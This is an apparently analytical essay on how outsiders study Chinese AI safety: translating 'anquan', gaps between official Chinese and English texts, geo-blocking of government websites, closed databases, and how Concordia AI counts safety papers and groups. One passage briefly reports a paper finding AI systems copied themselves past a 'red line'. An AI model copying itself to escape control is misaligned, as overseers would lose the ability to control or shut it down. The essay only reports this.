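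Every translator of this material has to decide how to render *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". Ding's translation of the CAICT report uses "Safety/Security" in its title, which shows the ambiguity but would be hard to keep up through a long document. In the mid-2026 issue, ChinAI dropped the slash and reported that CAICT's "AI Safety benchmark" had found "content security" generally controllable. Chinese uses *anquan* in both terms, so a Chinese reader sees content security as a branch of AI safety, while the English suggests two separate subjects.

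CSET often translates *anquan* as "safety and security", which keeps both meanings but can make it look as though the Chinese drafters listed two separate aims. China's standards body uses "security" in the official English title of its main standard on generative AI, while CSET groups the same text under "safety standards". Someone searching for Chinese rules on "AI safety" may therefore find the standard under one name and miss it under the other. CSET's summary does explain that the text mostly concerns content the Party objects to, and that explanation helps readers more than any choice of word.

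Translating *anquan* as "safety" or "security" can change how a whole argument sounds. Zhou Hui, the legal scholar behind the Model Law, took part in drafting the AI+ plan. In an interview he described the drafters' consensus as 不发展才是最大的不安全, which Zhang translates as "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk". Literally, it means that not developing is the greatest absence of *anquan*. Zhou seems to be playing down AI accidents if the term is translated as "safety risk", but "insecurity" makes this seem an ordinary point about national strength, that a country which falls behind becomes vulnerable. The sentence alone doesn't settle which he meant, though the second reading fits better with his later proposal to let the State Council suspend dangerous AI development.

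A change in word order can also mislead readers. CnAISDA's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Its English name, the China AI Safety and Development Association, puts safety before development and replaces "research network" with "association".

The network's Chinese name puts development before *anquan*, as Chinese official language routinely does, including in the formula in Xi's Shanghai speech that gives the two equal weight. The order therefore isn't good evidence that the members care less about safety. The English name puts safety first, probably in part with foreign readers in mind, since this makes it sound more like the institutes in Britain and the United States. Readers who take the English name at face value may overestimate the priority of safety. If they then discover the Chinese name, they may overcorrect and conclude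 that the network presents itself as a safety body to foreigners and a development body at home.

### When the official English differs

Chinese official bodies often publish English versions of important texts, and many foreigners quote these as if they were the originals. Sabine Mokry, in *What's Lost in Translation?*, describes a 2022 study that checked how far they can be trusted. Mokry took 91 foreign-policy speeches and documents from 2013 to 2019, and compared selected passages on the government's view of the world, its goals and the means it meant to use. She sorted the differences into three types:

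- Minor differences leave the meaning alone, as when "international situation" becomes "world".
- Differences in degree make the same point more or less strongly. In the Chinese report to the 2017 Party congress, China would "push forward the establishment" of a community of shared future, while in the English it would "build" one.
- Substantive differences change the meaning. The Chinese report spoke of accelerating the transformation of global governance, whereas the English had China encouraging its "evolution".

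More than half of the documents contained some difference, and almost half contained at least one difference of degree or substance. Mokry judged that 91% of the substantive differences altered the intentions the government signalled. In 70% of them, the Chinese version signalled more ambitions at odds with existing international rules than the English did. The Chinese versions also tended to be more detailed. For example, the Chinese text of Xi's 2016 G20 speech contained a long description of problems in the international environment that the English left out.

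Every report to a Party congress contained differences, including an average of three differences of degree, while most of the leaders' domestic speeches and the policy papers contained none. This is a problem for outsiders because the congress reports are the most authoritative texts in the sample.

Mokry's percentages depend on her judgement of what counts as substantive, and some cases are debatable. One Chinese paper placed the United Nations at the core of the "current" system of global governance, and the official English translation dropped "current". Mokry calls this substantive because the Chinese text leaves room for a different system later, but another reader might call it minor. Her sample covers foreign policy and ends before China published most of its documents on frontier AI risk, so the 91% can't be assumed to hold for TC260's frameworks.

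Xi's Shanghai speech fits one of Mokry's findings, that the Chinese version contains more detail. The official English translation lost the link between the pace of AI and the pace of the response, so an English reader would underestimate Xi's concern about a danger. In Mokry's cases, an English reader would usually underestimate China's ambitions. So knowing that a translation is official isn't enough to tell which way it will mislead readers.

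Some of the differences are unintentional. Bell (2022), of the University of Technology Sydney, found the Chinese foreign ministry's translations to be "of variable quality" and suggested only that differences may occasionally be deliberate. Some translations are too literal. Melbourne Asia Review's *The potential risks of standardising China's translated foreign affairs discourse* gives the example of *xuanchuan* (宣传), the Chinese term for publicity and external communication. The government used to translate it as "propaganda", which is literally correct but has a negative meaning in English that the government never wanted.

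Foreign translators also make mistakes, which sometimes make China sound more aggressive. Pearls and Irritations' *'Hawkish' interpretations rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation* reports on a study of such readings of Xi's words. According to the study, Xi was talking about ideological and systemic tensions with the West in the speech concerned, not armed conflict.

### Have language models removed the barrier?

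Well before language models, people were asking whether translators were still needed. China Law and Policy's *Do We Still Need to Translate China's Laws?* (2015) raised the question because many more foreign scholars could read Chinese and many more Chinese lawyers could read English. Daum answered that translations were needed more than ever. The case for doing without translators is much stronger now that anyone can get a readable English version of a Chinese document in minutes.

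Machine translation can also be used to check official English translations. Mokry ran the Chinese originals through Google Translate and DeepL and compared the output with the government's English versions. Both tools showed every difference in degree that she had found by hand. Google Translate showed 94.7% of the substantive differences and DeepL 97.4%. Only one appeared in neither tool's output. The Chinese text called China a great power (大国) that had suffered humiliation, while the official English had only "a country". So someone who reads no Chinese can detect most of these changes if they think to compare the two versions.

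The usual examples of machine translation errors are becoming dated. ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?* translated a 2024 essay by a professional translator who had tested Google Translate and ChatGPT on an English sentence saying there was "limited evidence" that bilingual children learn to speak later. In an academic paper, this means the evidence is too weak to support the claim, but both programs produced Chinese saying there was some evidence for it. Models have improved so much since then that the essay is weak evidence about what they get wrong today. The mistake still matters because the Chinese sentence read smoothly and gave no sign of the error, and because hedges of this kind matter a lot in documents about AI risk.

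Messingschlager argues in *Lost in translation* that the deeper problem is political meaning, which AI tools flatten. His main example is "common prosperity", a slogan that Xi promoted in 2021. Western headlines announced a return to Maoism, while Chinese officials were explaining that the policy did not mean egalitarianism or robbing the rich. But people made that mistake, and Messingschlager himself says that Western governments employed plenty of Mandarin speakers at the time. The example shows that fluent readers can misjudge a slogan, but it isn't evidence that a language model would do worse. A good model that had read the officials' explanations might have done better than the headline writers.

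A reader still has to supply a question and some idea of where to look. ETO's *Introducing Scout*, which announced the service, explained that many leading Chinese technology outlets were "virtually unknown abroad", so most foreigners didn't know where to start. This is less of a problem than it was in 2023, because AI agents can now search hundreds of documents, but someone has to choose the search terms. A search for 人工智能安全, the obvious Chinese for "AI safety", also brings up rules on political content and ordinary cybersecurity. A search for 失控, "loss of control", will find malfunctioning industrial machinery as well as AI escaping human direction. An agent can sort the results only if its user knows that these are different subjects and asks it to separate them.

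A translator who knows the field also adds context unprompted. CAICT's report cited KawaiiGPT, a tool for criminals that anyone could install in under five minutes, as evidence that open-source AI makes misuse easier. ChinAI relayed this claim, then quoted another analysis that called such tools "technically underwhelming". A perfect translation alone would have left readers more worried about KawaiiGPT than they should have been. A language model could also find the second analysis if told to check the report's claims as well as translate them.

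Set phrases are harder to notice because they often look ordinary in English. Reset DOC's *Chinese-English Communication Risks* discusses Deng Xiaoping's "material civilization", a literal translation that sounds like a term from archaeology. Deng was referring to economic policy, including market reform and opening the country to foreign investment. That phrase is odd enough to make a foreign reader pause, but "controllable" AI and "equal weight to development and security" read as ordinary English. A reader who doesn't recognise them as set phrases has no reason to ask a model how officials have used them before.

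## How much of the Chinese record can be read from abroad?

Many Chinese official websites don't load outside China, a problem that translation tools can't solve. Some block foreign visitors on purpose, while others fail because internet traffic into China is slow and unreliable. Since 2023, foreigners have also lost access to some of the commercial databases they relied on to check official claims.

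### A test of 13,508 government websites

The best measurement comes from *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026). In November 2025, Brussee, a researcher at Leiden University, tried to open all 13,508 government websites listed in China's official register. He sent the requests through home internet connections in 14 countries and regions so that they would look like ordinary visits. He tried each website three times from each place, waiting up to 15 seconds each time.

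From Shanghai, the baseline, 91.3% of the websites opened normally. About two-thirds opened from Hong Kong and Taiwan. Fewer than half opened from each of the other locations, ranging from 46.7% in the Netherlands to 49.7% in South Africa.

A website can be unreachable without being blocked, so Brussee sorted the failures by the error they produced. Between 5.5% and 7% of websites returned "403 Forbidden", a code meaning that the server received the request and refused it. He compared these with the results from Shanghai, checked some by hand, and found that virtually all were deliberate. In another 2.8% of cases, the domain name system, which looks up a website's numerical address, didn't return one. He counted these failures as blocking too, because accidental ones are easy to fix and, in the dozens of cases he checked, only lookups from outside China failed.

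The largest group, 38% to 40% of requests from outside the mainland, simply timed out. Brussee thinks these failures are mostly accidental. He traced one request from the Netherlands to a provincial department in Shaanxi, and found that it entered China fairly quickly but then bounced between data centres in several cities until it failed. Time-outs were also most common far from China's main internet gateways. If officials were using them to hide things, one would expect many in Xinjiang and Tibet, but there were few. (Tibet's government does block foreigners, but through the domain name system.)

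From the United States, Brussee counted 1,125 websites with explicit blocking, or 8.3%. Some of the websites that timed out may also refuse foreigners, but a timeout doesn't show whether they do. Applying the American refusal rate of 5.6% to them raises the total to 1,420 websites, or 10.5%. That may be a little low, because 5.6% is a share of all websites, and almost one in ten of those whose servers responded refused.

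Some deliberate blocks also look like technical faults. Every website of Shaoyang, a city in Hunan, returned a "bad gateway" error to visitors abroad. Brussee found that the network delivering the pages sent these visitors to servers in Europe that never supplied the content. When he directed a request to a server in China instead, a firewall rejected it.

The overall figure is a poor measure of how much information foreigners lose, because each website counts once, whether it belongs to a ministry or a county, and 84% of them belong to prefectures, counties or their departments. National websites were easier to open than local ones. *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China*, an earlier study that Brussee co-wrote for the Berlin think tank MERICS, tested 517 of the most visited government websites. On average 74% opened from abroad, and only 3% showed explicit blocking.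 The two samples differ too much to show whether blocking has grown, but popular websites seem easier to reach.

Blocking may since have spread to more prominent institutions. In *China's 'Reverse Firewall'*, Li (2026) reported in June that the websites of three ministries and the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, were no longer reachable from many foreign locations. The report needs confirmation because Li writes for The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Communist Party, and the article does not name its technical specialists. The ministries deal with civil affairs, natural resources and housing, and none is an important AI regulator.

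### Why a local official would block foreigners

Brussee's explanation starts with the incentives of the officials who run the websites. Since 2019 the State Council's General Office has organised yearly inspections whose results can affect an official's promotion. A website fails automatically if it leaks state secrets or provokes serious public criticism. It also fails if it often loads too slowly, but inspectors don't have to test it from abroad. So officials who block foreign visitors reduce the risk of leaks and criticism without raising the risk of failing on speed.

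In spring 2022 the State Council told officials to prevent leaks through "data aggregation", in which someone combines harmless documents to reveal a secret. Since that October, Anhui province has consistently blocked foreign visitors from at least 51 websites under the provincial government. Henan blocks them from 41. The Supreme People's Court has kept its Chinese-language website closed to everyone outside the mainland since September 2023.

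The central government probably didn't order the geo-blocking in any detail. No public policy document mentions it, methods vary from place to place, and some authorities have lifted their blocks. The national legislature blocked most foreign visitors to its website for three days in May 2024. Jiangxi province blocked foreign access to its provincial websites early in 2025 but had stopped by November, although five of its cities were still blocking theirs. Brussee calls the evidence about motives circumstantial. One local website in Zhejiang displays a message to foreign visitors saying that their address was blocked after a suspected attack, but the same message appeared for addresses that had never contacted the site before.

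### The databases that closed in 2023

China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest academic database, holds an estimated 90% or more of Chinese scholarly publications, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'* (2023). In June 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began investigating CNKI over "sensitive information" about major projects and core technologies, as South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily* reported. In March 2023, CNKI's operator told foreign libraries that it would suspend their access to several databases from 1 April, citing CAC's new rules on sending data abroad. Foreign users could no longer download dissertations, conference proceedings, patents or statistics.

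CNKI was also withdrawing journal articles because an antitrust investigation had revealed copyright problems. *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (Council on East Asian Libraries, 2023) objected that CNKI was deleting the index entries for withdrawn articles, so researchers couldn't even find out that the articles existed.

Most of the suspended material came back. Lingnan University Library (2023), in Hong Kong, announced in July 2023 that its readers could use the dissertations again. Other foreign users waited longer. East View's *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2024), from CNKI's American distributor, shows that in March 2024 only dissertations in the humanities, social sciences and economics had reopened, for testing. The remaining subjects had reopened by April, though East View still listed patents as suspended. California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources*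 (2024) confirmed that the University of California could use the dissertations again, but some journal articles were still missing. The 2023 reports that foreigners can't read Chinese dissertations are therefore out of date.

Corporate databases are harder to use from abroad. Wind, a financial data provider, stopped supplying overseas clients with detailed data on Chinese companies. Qichacha, which people use to look up a company's owners and managers, began requiring a Chinese phone number. A competitor, Tianyancha, opened only for visitors with a mainland internet address, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty*. In November 2025 another competitor, Aiqicha, still displayed a notice that it did not support visits from outside the mainland. The evidence on Wind, Qichacha and Tianyancha dates mainly from 2023, so it is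 less certain that their restrictions remain in 2026.

In May 2023 Lingling Wei of The Wall Street Journal reported that American think tanks had helped provoke the restrictions (quoted at length in Schneider and Zhang, 2023, *China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime*). According to Wei's unnamed sources, studies by CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) had alarmed senior officials by using public Chinese data on sensitive subjects. CSET's "Silicon Twist", for example, analysed thousands of purchasing records to show how the Chinese military obtained American-designed AI chips, and described how Washington could cut off the supply. The sources also said CAC had told data providers in March 2023 to restrict foreign access to company registrations, patents, procurement documents, academic journals and statistical yearbooks.

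The timing supports only part of this account. CSET published "Silicon Twist" in June 2022, the same month CAC opened its investigation of CNKI, and CAC finalised its rules on data exports in July. One report is unlikely to have prompted both actions within weeks, though older studies could also have worried officials. The studies more plausibly affected how CAC applied its rules the following spring, especially to procurement records. A CSET spokeswoman said the centre had no insight into the cause, according to Bloomberg's *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says*.

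### Image, security or bad connections?

Some observers think the Chinese government restricts access to control what foreigners say about the country. Others blame cybersecurity rules or commercial and technical problems. Each explanation fits some cases much better than others. Bad connections account for most of the unreachable government websites, and copyright accounts for many of the missing journal articles.

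The security review is the most plausible explanation for the loss of access from abroad to CNKI's dissertations and yearbooks. In 2023 Berkeley's library heard that access would resume once publishers had met CAC's requirements, and it did about a year later. A government that wanted to keep dissertations from American analysts would be unlikely to have restored access. It could have had sensitive ones removed first, but that is hard to check because CNKI deletes index entries.

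Wei's report about the think tanks fits company and procurement records better. Even with those records, officials may have cared less about China's image than about American sanctions, since "Silicon Twist" gave Washington practical advice. The clearest case of image control in the MERICS study concerns Xinjiang. After foreign researchers used census data as evidence of human rights violations, at least three local governments removed reports containing population figures and later reposted them without the sensitive sections.

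The explanations also overlap, because Chinese officials define cybersecurity broadly. According to Brussee, their definition covers leaks, foreign data-mining and damaging public opinion as well as hacking. An official who blocks foreigners to avoid embarrassment can therefore sincerely call it a security measure.

### What this means for AI safety

Most English writing on Chinese AI safety relies on material that these restrictions hardly affect. Chinese researchers post papers on arXiv, an American repository, and developers upload open-weight models to foreign platforms. Geo-blocking therefore has little effect on paper counts based on open repositories. The government also wants foreigners to read many of its national policy texts.

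| Material | Access from abroad |
|---|---|
| Research papers and open-weight models on foreign platforms | Open |
| National plans, regulations and TC260 frameworks | Mostly open, if published |
| Dissertations | Open to CNKI subscribers since April 2024 |
| CAC's national list of approved AI services | Public, but lists only approvals |
| Provincial registrations, local policy and penalties | Uneven, because of blocking and time-outs |
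| Procurement notices and company records | Restricted on some commercial platforms |

CAC's registry is split between a national list and provincial ones. Provincial offices register products that use an already approved model, and their lists appear on local websites and social media accounts. The national list shows which services passed, but not their test results or which services CAC rejected. Citizens can't request the results under China's freedom-of-information rules because, as MERICS points out, those rules don't cover Party bodies, and CAC counts as one.

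Records of enforcement are often local too. If a provincial office orders a chatbot's operator to fix it, a notice may appear only on that office's website. If a city hires a company to test AI models, the evidence may be a procurement notice. Foreigners can easily find research papers and national statements but have much more trouble finding out what inspectors do. MERICS predicted that the government would show observers "the big plans but not the (often messy) implementation". Someone who reads only the pages that load abroad could wrongly conclude that China's AI rules mostly go unenforced.

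Nobody seems to have measured how much AI material the unreachable websites contain, so it would be a mistake to assume that they are full of evidence of strict enforcement. A researcher could check by running the same searches from a mainland connection and from abroad and comparing the results. The loss is probably smaller for AI than Brussee's averages suggest, because many leading developers have their headquarters in Beijing, Shanghai or Guangdong, and websites around those gateways had some of the lowest time-out rates. Anhui is an exception. The AI company iFlytek is based in its capital, Hefei, and both the province and the city block access from abroad.

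The missing records of local penalties could show whether regulators punish companies, but they would reveal little about frontier AI risk, which no enforceable rule covers.

National texts can also be missing because the government never published them, so Chinese readers can't see them either. MERICS estimated how many by looking for gaps in the serial numbers of State Council documents. If numbers 5 and 7 are public, for instance, number 6 must exist. The published share fell from 88% in 2015 to 68% in 2022, and disclosure of documents on science and innovation began to decline after 2017. The science ministry kept its five-year plan for 2021–2025 secret. These figures end before most of China's AI safety documents appeared, so they can't show how many of those are missing.

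In 2023, just after CSET lost access to data, its acting director of external affairs warned that such losses could lead to exaggerated ideas of China's technical abilities, based on "hearsay and anecdotes". The warning applies equally to exaggerated ideas of Chinese recklessness or caution.

### WeChat, deleted posts and saved copies

Chinese regulators, laboratories, companies and journalists publish much of their material on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, through public accounts that work rather like blogs. Anyone with a link can usually open an article in a browser. Finding articles is harder, because foreign search engines cover WeChat poorly and searching inside the app requires an account. MERICS found that new users needed an existing user to vouch for them, and that people with no contacts on WeChat had to pay a go-between to arrange this.

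Posts also disappear, either because authors withdraw them or because platforms such as WeChat censor their users at the government's direction, as Cybersecurity for Democracy's *The Locknet* explains. China Digital Times, a US-based website, saves articles that have vanished from the Chinese internet. Its *【404文库】中国数字时代2026年11月404文章统计* (2026) reports 39 deletions found in November 2026 and 2,785 articles in the whole archive. That month's main subjects included a prison sentence for a man who had demanded unpaid wages and the suicide of an associate professor, but not AI safety. This is weak evidence that censors leave AI safety alone, because an archive of politically sensitive writing could easily miss a post about testing that a company quietly withdrew.

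Official documents mostly disappear for mundane reasons. In July 2023 MERICS tried 3,863 links to policy documents and other official material from 2021, and only 78% still worked. Most of the others led to websites that had changed or wouldn't load. In about 2% of cases the website worked but the document was gone. MERICS didn't check whether copies existed elsewhere, so some of the missing documents may still be online.

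Researchers protect themselves by saving pages in archives such as the American Wayback Machine, and Brussee cites saved copies of many of the Chinese documents he uses. A copy of the first version also lets readers spot later edits, as in the Xinjiang reports. Archives help less with geo-blocking, because a foreign archive's computers usually connect from abroad and are blocked too. Brussee used the Wayback Machine to work out when Anhui started blocking, but someone with a mainland connection has to copy any pages the archive never managed to load.

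Foreigners can sometimes get such a connection through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. Most established VPN companies have no servers in China. Some services for Chinese people living abroad do, but Brussee considers their security and reliability uncertain. The China Project also found vendors on the shopping site Taobao who sold material from the restricted databases.

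The remaining option is to ask someone in China. When CNKI closed its databases, Vilma Seeberg, an emerita professor at Kent State University, told Times Higher Education that wider restrictions would mean asking contacts "to take risks to send us the data". China revised its anti-espionage law that spring to cover documents and data related to national security, but didn't define the term. Victor Shih of the University of California San Diego warned that even publicly available information could now fall under the law. A contact can probably forward a WeChat article about AI testing safely, but passing on an internal document is far more dangerous. The contact has to guess how risky it is to send material in between, such as a local notice that foreigners can't open.

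## How does Concordia AI count AI safety work in China?

Concordia AI's staff work in Beijing and read Chinese, so they avoid most of the obstacles that foreigners face. They publish much of what they find in English. Concordia AI is a certified social enterprise, meaning a business with a social purpose, and calls itself the only one in China that focuses on AI safety and governance. Its staff also advise on policy, help build up technical safety research in China and promote international cooperation, so they take part in some of the activity they describe.

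Concordia's main publication is a series of reports on the state of AI safety in China. The first appeared in October 2023, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit, where Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, shared it with other attendees. More editions followed in May 2024, in 2025 and in July 2026. Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) explain their counting method in the May 2024 edition, *The State of AI Safety in China*, a set of 107 slides. Between editions, Concordia publishes a newsletter, which reached its 31st regular brief in October 2026. It also maintains two public databases, one of Chinese AI policy documents and the other of technical safety papers and the groups that write them.

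Many people abroad depend on this work. By May 2024 Concordia had briefed more than a dozen organisations, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution, on its first report, and Jeffrey Ding had recommended the report in ChinAI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks by experts from many countries, lists Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng among its contributors. A mistake in Concordia's figures could therefore reach many readers who can't easily notice it.

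The 2026 edition covers July 2025 to June 2026. Its main research finding is that output has grown fast. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. It identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Lab had co-authored about one paper in ten. *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode that draws heavily on Concordia's work, mentions that five out of ten companies publish safety evaluations.

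### What gets into the database

For the May 2024 edition, Zhou, Ng and Tse built their list of papers and groups roughly as follows.

1. They collected preprints and published papers from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially.
2. They concentrated on AI safety and left out AI security, such as protecting a model's data or guarding the buildings where developers train it. Where the two overlap, as with the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, the topic stayed in.
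3. They excluded lethal autonomous weapons, in order to focus on non-military risks.
4. They kept only papers on frontier models. These were mainly large general-purpose models, with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as examples, and AI models for scientific research.
5. They sorted the papers by research direction. The directions included alignment, robustness to attacks, the monitoring of models, and "systemic safety", a category for wider problems such as deepfakes and the misuse of AI in science.
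6. To find research groups, they took the last two or three names on each paper, whom they call "anchor" authors, because these people had probably guided the work. A group made the list if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on three or more papers.

Counting only work on frontier models can easily mislead readers, because "frontier" describes the model studied, not the harm the researchers wanted to prevent. A method for watermarking a large model's output can count as frontier safety research, although nobody expects watermarks to stop a catastrophe. A study of how deception arises in a small model doesn't count, even if the results would help with larger ones. Zhou, Ng and Tse accept that they miss many relevant papers this way, because they preferred a clearly defined list they could be confident about.

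The same rule affects which kinds of research look neglected. Concordia found little work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. Zhou, Ng and Tse attribute this partly to the fact that much interpretability research uses smaller models. A reader who missed that remark might conclude that Chinese researchers weren't interested in the subject.

Careful people could disagree about whether to count some of the papers that qualify. Shanghai AI Lab's FLAMES, for example, is a set of tests covering standard principles of harmlessness along with Chinese values such as harmony. Zhou, Ng and Tse include it among their notable examples of research on evaluating models. Testing whether a model holds the values its developers intended is a normal part of alignment research, but a model's respect for harmony has little to do with whether it can help someone build a weapon.

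The count also depends on what "Chinese" means. The 11 groups on the 2024 list included Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company. They also included ByteDance, which Concordia left off its map of the groups because researchers in the United States had done the relevant work. Including both is defensible for measuring what Chinese institutions and scientists contribute to the field. But ByteDance's team in the United States is irrelevant to someone who wants to know how many people in China could advise a regulator or inspect a model.

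A database of papers also misses unpublished research. At an event held around WAIC in July 2026, the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, saw a presentation on isolating the hazardous parts of a model so that developers could switch them off. According to the show notes, searches in English and Chinese found no paper on the project. Companies in particular may choose never to publish such work.

Concordia AI excludes AI security, which helps prevent overcounting because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". Zhou, Ng and Tse found, for example, that the *anquan* work of Chinese industry associations concentrated on content and data security.

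### How 13 groups became 11

Concordia's first report listed 13 key research groups. Its second, seven months later, listed 11, even though Zhou, Ng and Tse report that interest in the field was growing.

Concordia removed five of the 13 groups because they had published too little relevant work since 2023. It then merged two groups at Tsinghua University because the same professor, Huang Minlie, led the relevant research at both, which left seven. Concordia added four groups, bringing the total to 11: ByteDance's Responsible AI team and one laboratory each at Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tsinghua.

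Concordia dropped the five groups because they didn't meet what Zhou, Ng and Tse call "a much higher bar for inclusion", which required three frontier safety papers over the past year. If Concordia had kept them, the list would have grown to 16 despite the merger. Some of the five may have given up safety research, which would also have made them fail the new test. But four new groups met the higher bar, and Concordia's count of papers more than doubled over the same period. A report that China had lost two of its 13 safety groups would therefore get the trend backwards, even though both numbers are correct.

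Under the three-paper rule, a laboratory qualifies only if a single professor supervises at least three safety papers in a year. A laboratory with three professors who each supervised two would not qualify, even though it produced six papers. The rule is good at finding people who keep returning to the subject, but it probably misses some institutions where many people work on safety occasionally.

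Concordia also tried to judge the groups' quality. It found that eight of the 11 had an anchor author who had won or come close to winning a best-paper award at a leading conference, or who ranked in the top 2% of their field in a citation-based index. Zhou, Ng and Tse call these measures "incomplete and lagging". The measures cover the scientists' whole careers, so they are decent evidence of talent but weak evidence of the quality of the safety papers, which may be some of these scientists' first on the subject.

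By December 2024 the list had grown to 24 groups. Concordia AI kept its three-paper rule and suggested that more researchers might be making frontier safety a main focus. Part of the increase could also come from the longer period the database covered, which was about 20 months, compared with 13 in the May edition. A professor who supervises one safety paper every six months would have had two papers by the first date and three by the second, and could have joined the list without publishing any faster. This explanation holds only if Concordia counted papers from the whole period.

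It is less certain that Concordia used the same rule for the 28 groups in the 2026 edition, and EconoTimes doesn't mention one. There is some reason to suspect a change, because the monthly count of papers roughly tripled between 2024 and April 2026 while the number of groups rose by only a sixth. The established groups may have written most of the extra papers. If they didn't, Concordia probably raised the threshold again or counted over a shorter period, and the figures of 24 and 28 aren't comparable.

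### From six papers a month to more than fifty

The number of papers per month is the figure that others repeat most readily.

| Period | Frontier safety papers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About April to October 2023 | 6 on average | Zhou, Ng and Tse |
| About November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 on average | Zhou, Ng and Tse |
| 2024 | About 18 on average | Concordia AI |
| June 2025 | Around 36 | EconoTimes |
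| April 2026 | 57 | EconoTimes |

The early figures are averages over six months or more, whereas the last two are for single months. Researchers tend to post papers around conference deadlines, so a single month can be unusually busy. April 2026 doesn't seem to have been an exception, though, because output was 50 to 60 papers a month by the middle of that year, according to the podcast.

On the podcast, Labenz also describes a rise of more than tenfold from "a couple of papers a month in 2023". Concordia's own reports put the 2023 figure at six or seven, which makes the increase eightfold or ninefold. Labenz may have been speaking loosely, or may have meant the first months of 2023, before the older database begins. But a lower figure for 2023 would also result if Concordia had tightened its rules and recounted the earlier years. Anyone can check this in the current database. If it still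 contains about 18 papers a month for 2024, the rules probably haven't changed much.

Even if the rules stayed the same, the growth has to be compared with that of AI research in general, which has expanded enormously since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese institutions published 700 papers a month on large models in 2023 and 5,600 in 2026. If seven a month were about safety in 2023 and 56 in 2026, safety's share would be 1% in both years. China would have eight times as much safety research, but its researchers would be giving safety no higher priority. The published series doesn't include the total number of papers, so it can't show whether safety's share has risen or fallen.

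Counting only papers on frontier models may also have inflated the growth. In 2023 many people who studied how to fool AI systems were still working on image classifiers and other small models, so their papers didn't qualify. Much of the field then switched to large language models, and those who did entered the count without becoming any more interested in safety. If Concordia still treats a model as capable as GPT-3.5 as frontier, almost any language model a researcher would choose to study in 2026 qualifies. If it has raised that threshold, the early and late figures measure different things.

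Concordia used a better measure in its review of 2024, which gave both the number of WAIC forums on AI safety and governance and the total number of forums. Ten of 133 forums were on these topics in 2023 and 15 of 107 in 2024, so the share rose from 7.5% to 14%. At the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, none of the AI forums was about safety or governance in either year. These figures are some evidence of priorities, although Concordia itself hosted a safety forum at WAIC in 2024, which was presumably one of the 15.

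Comparing countries requires a second count made under the same rules. Labenz guessed that researchers in the United States and other English-speaking countries publish between 50 and a few hundred safety papers a month. China's output would equal their combined total at the low end of that range and be several times smaller at the high end. He concluded that the gap was a few multiples rather than orders of magnitude, and such a wide estimate can't support much more than that.

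A count of papers also gives the same weight to important and trivial work. The podcast discusses a Chinese paper from December 2024 reporting that AI systems had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. That paper would add as much to a monthly total as a small variation on a known way of getting round a chatbot's safeguards. Sorting papers by research direction helps a little. Concordia found that alignment and robustness remained the most common subjects in 2024, while interpretability grew from a small base and 17 papers had "agent" in the title. None of this shows whether anybody used the results. A developer may have applied one of these papers to a model with millions of users and ignored the other 200 from that year.

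The raw number is still the right one for some purposes. A foreign institute looking for Chinese collaborators needs to know how many there are rather than their share of Chinese computer scientists, and Concordia's figures are strong evidence that there are far more than in 2023. The series has been less useful for prediction. Output held steady throughout 2024, so early in 2025 Concordia suggested that interest might have levelled off. It expected the same pace in 2025, though it said the pace might quicken. By June, monthly output was about twice the 2024 average.

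### Concordia's access and interests

Zhou, Ng and Tse include a conflict-of-interest statement at the end of their report. They describe Concordia as independent, with no affiliation to, or funding from, any government or political group. They also disclose that it has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, which they say were unrelated to the report. The statement doesn't name the companies or give the amounts, so readers can't tell whether any of the developers Concordia assesses were also its clients.

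An organisation like Concordia has few other sources of funding. EconoTimes cites an October 2026 ChinaTalk essay by Nick Corvino, who wrote that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" because philanthropy is limited. Foreign nonprofits must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner to finance activities there, and money for temporary projects must pass through the partner's bank account. Corvino argues that these conditions favour work inside established institutions and leave commercial safety providers dependent on paying customers. Concordia's consulting is therefore unsurprising, but criticising a client can be as awkward as criticising a donor.

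Concordia also has ties to some of the bodies it writes about. In the 2024 report, Zhou, Ng and Tse judged that one committee of the AI Industry Alliance of China, which four government departments oversee, had been the alliance's most active on frontier safety. Near the end of the slides, they mention that Concordia is deputy chief expert of the alliance's safety governance committee, apparently the same one. Their account of the committee was hardly flattering, though, since they noted that its safety tests dealt more with content and data security than with frontier risks.

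Concordia's closest tie is with Shanghai AI Lab, with which it wrote a framework for managing frontier AI risk. The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, spoke at Concordia's WAIC forum in July 2026 and chairs TC260's working group on AI, WG9, which Concordia has joined. According to Concordia AI, the group's vice-chairs include people from CAICT and from a research institute of the police ministry. Membership lets Concordia's staff learn about standards that outsiders see only when TC260 publishes them, but the staff would also be reluctant to embarrass their colleagues in the group.

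These ties probably have little effect on the count of papers. The papers are public, the rules are simple, and anyone who suspects that Shanghai AI Lab gets generous treatment can check its entries. Concordia has more freedom in deciding which speeches to report and how to describe a vague policy. Its wish for international cooperation could also influence those choices, since foreign governments are more likely to talk to a country that seems to take the risks seriously. But its interests conflict, because an organisation that sells advice on AI safety also benefits if people think companies are doing too little.

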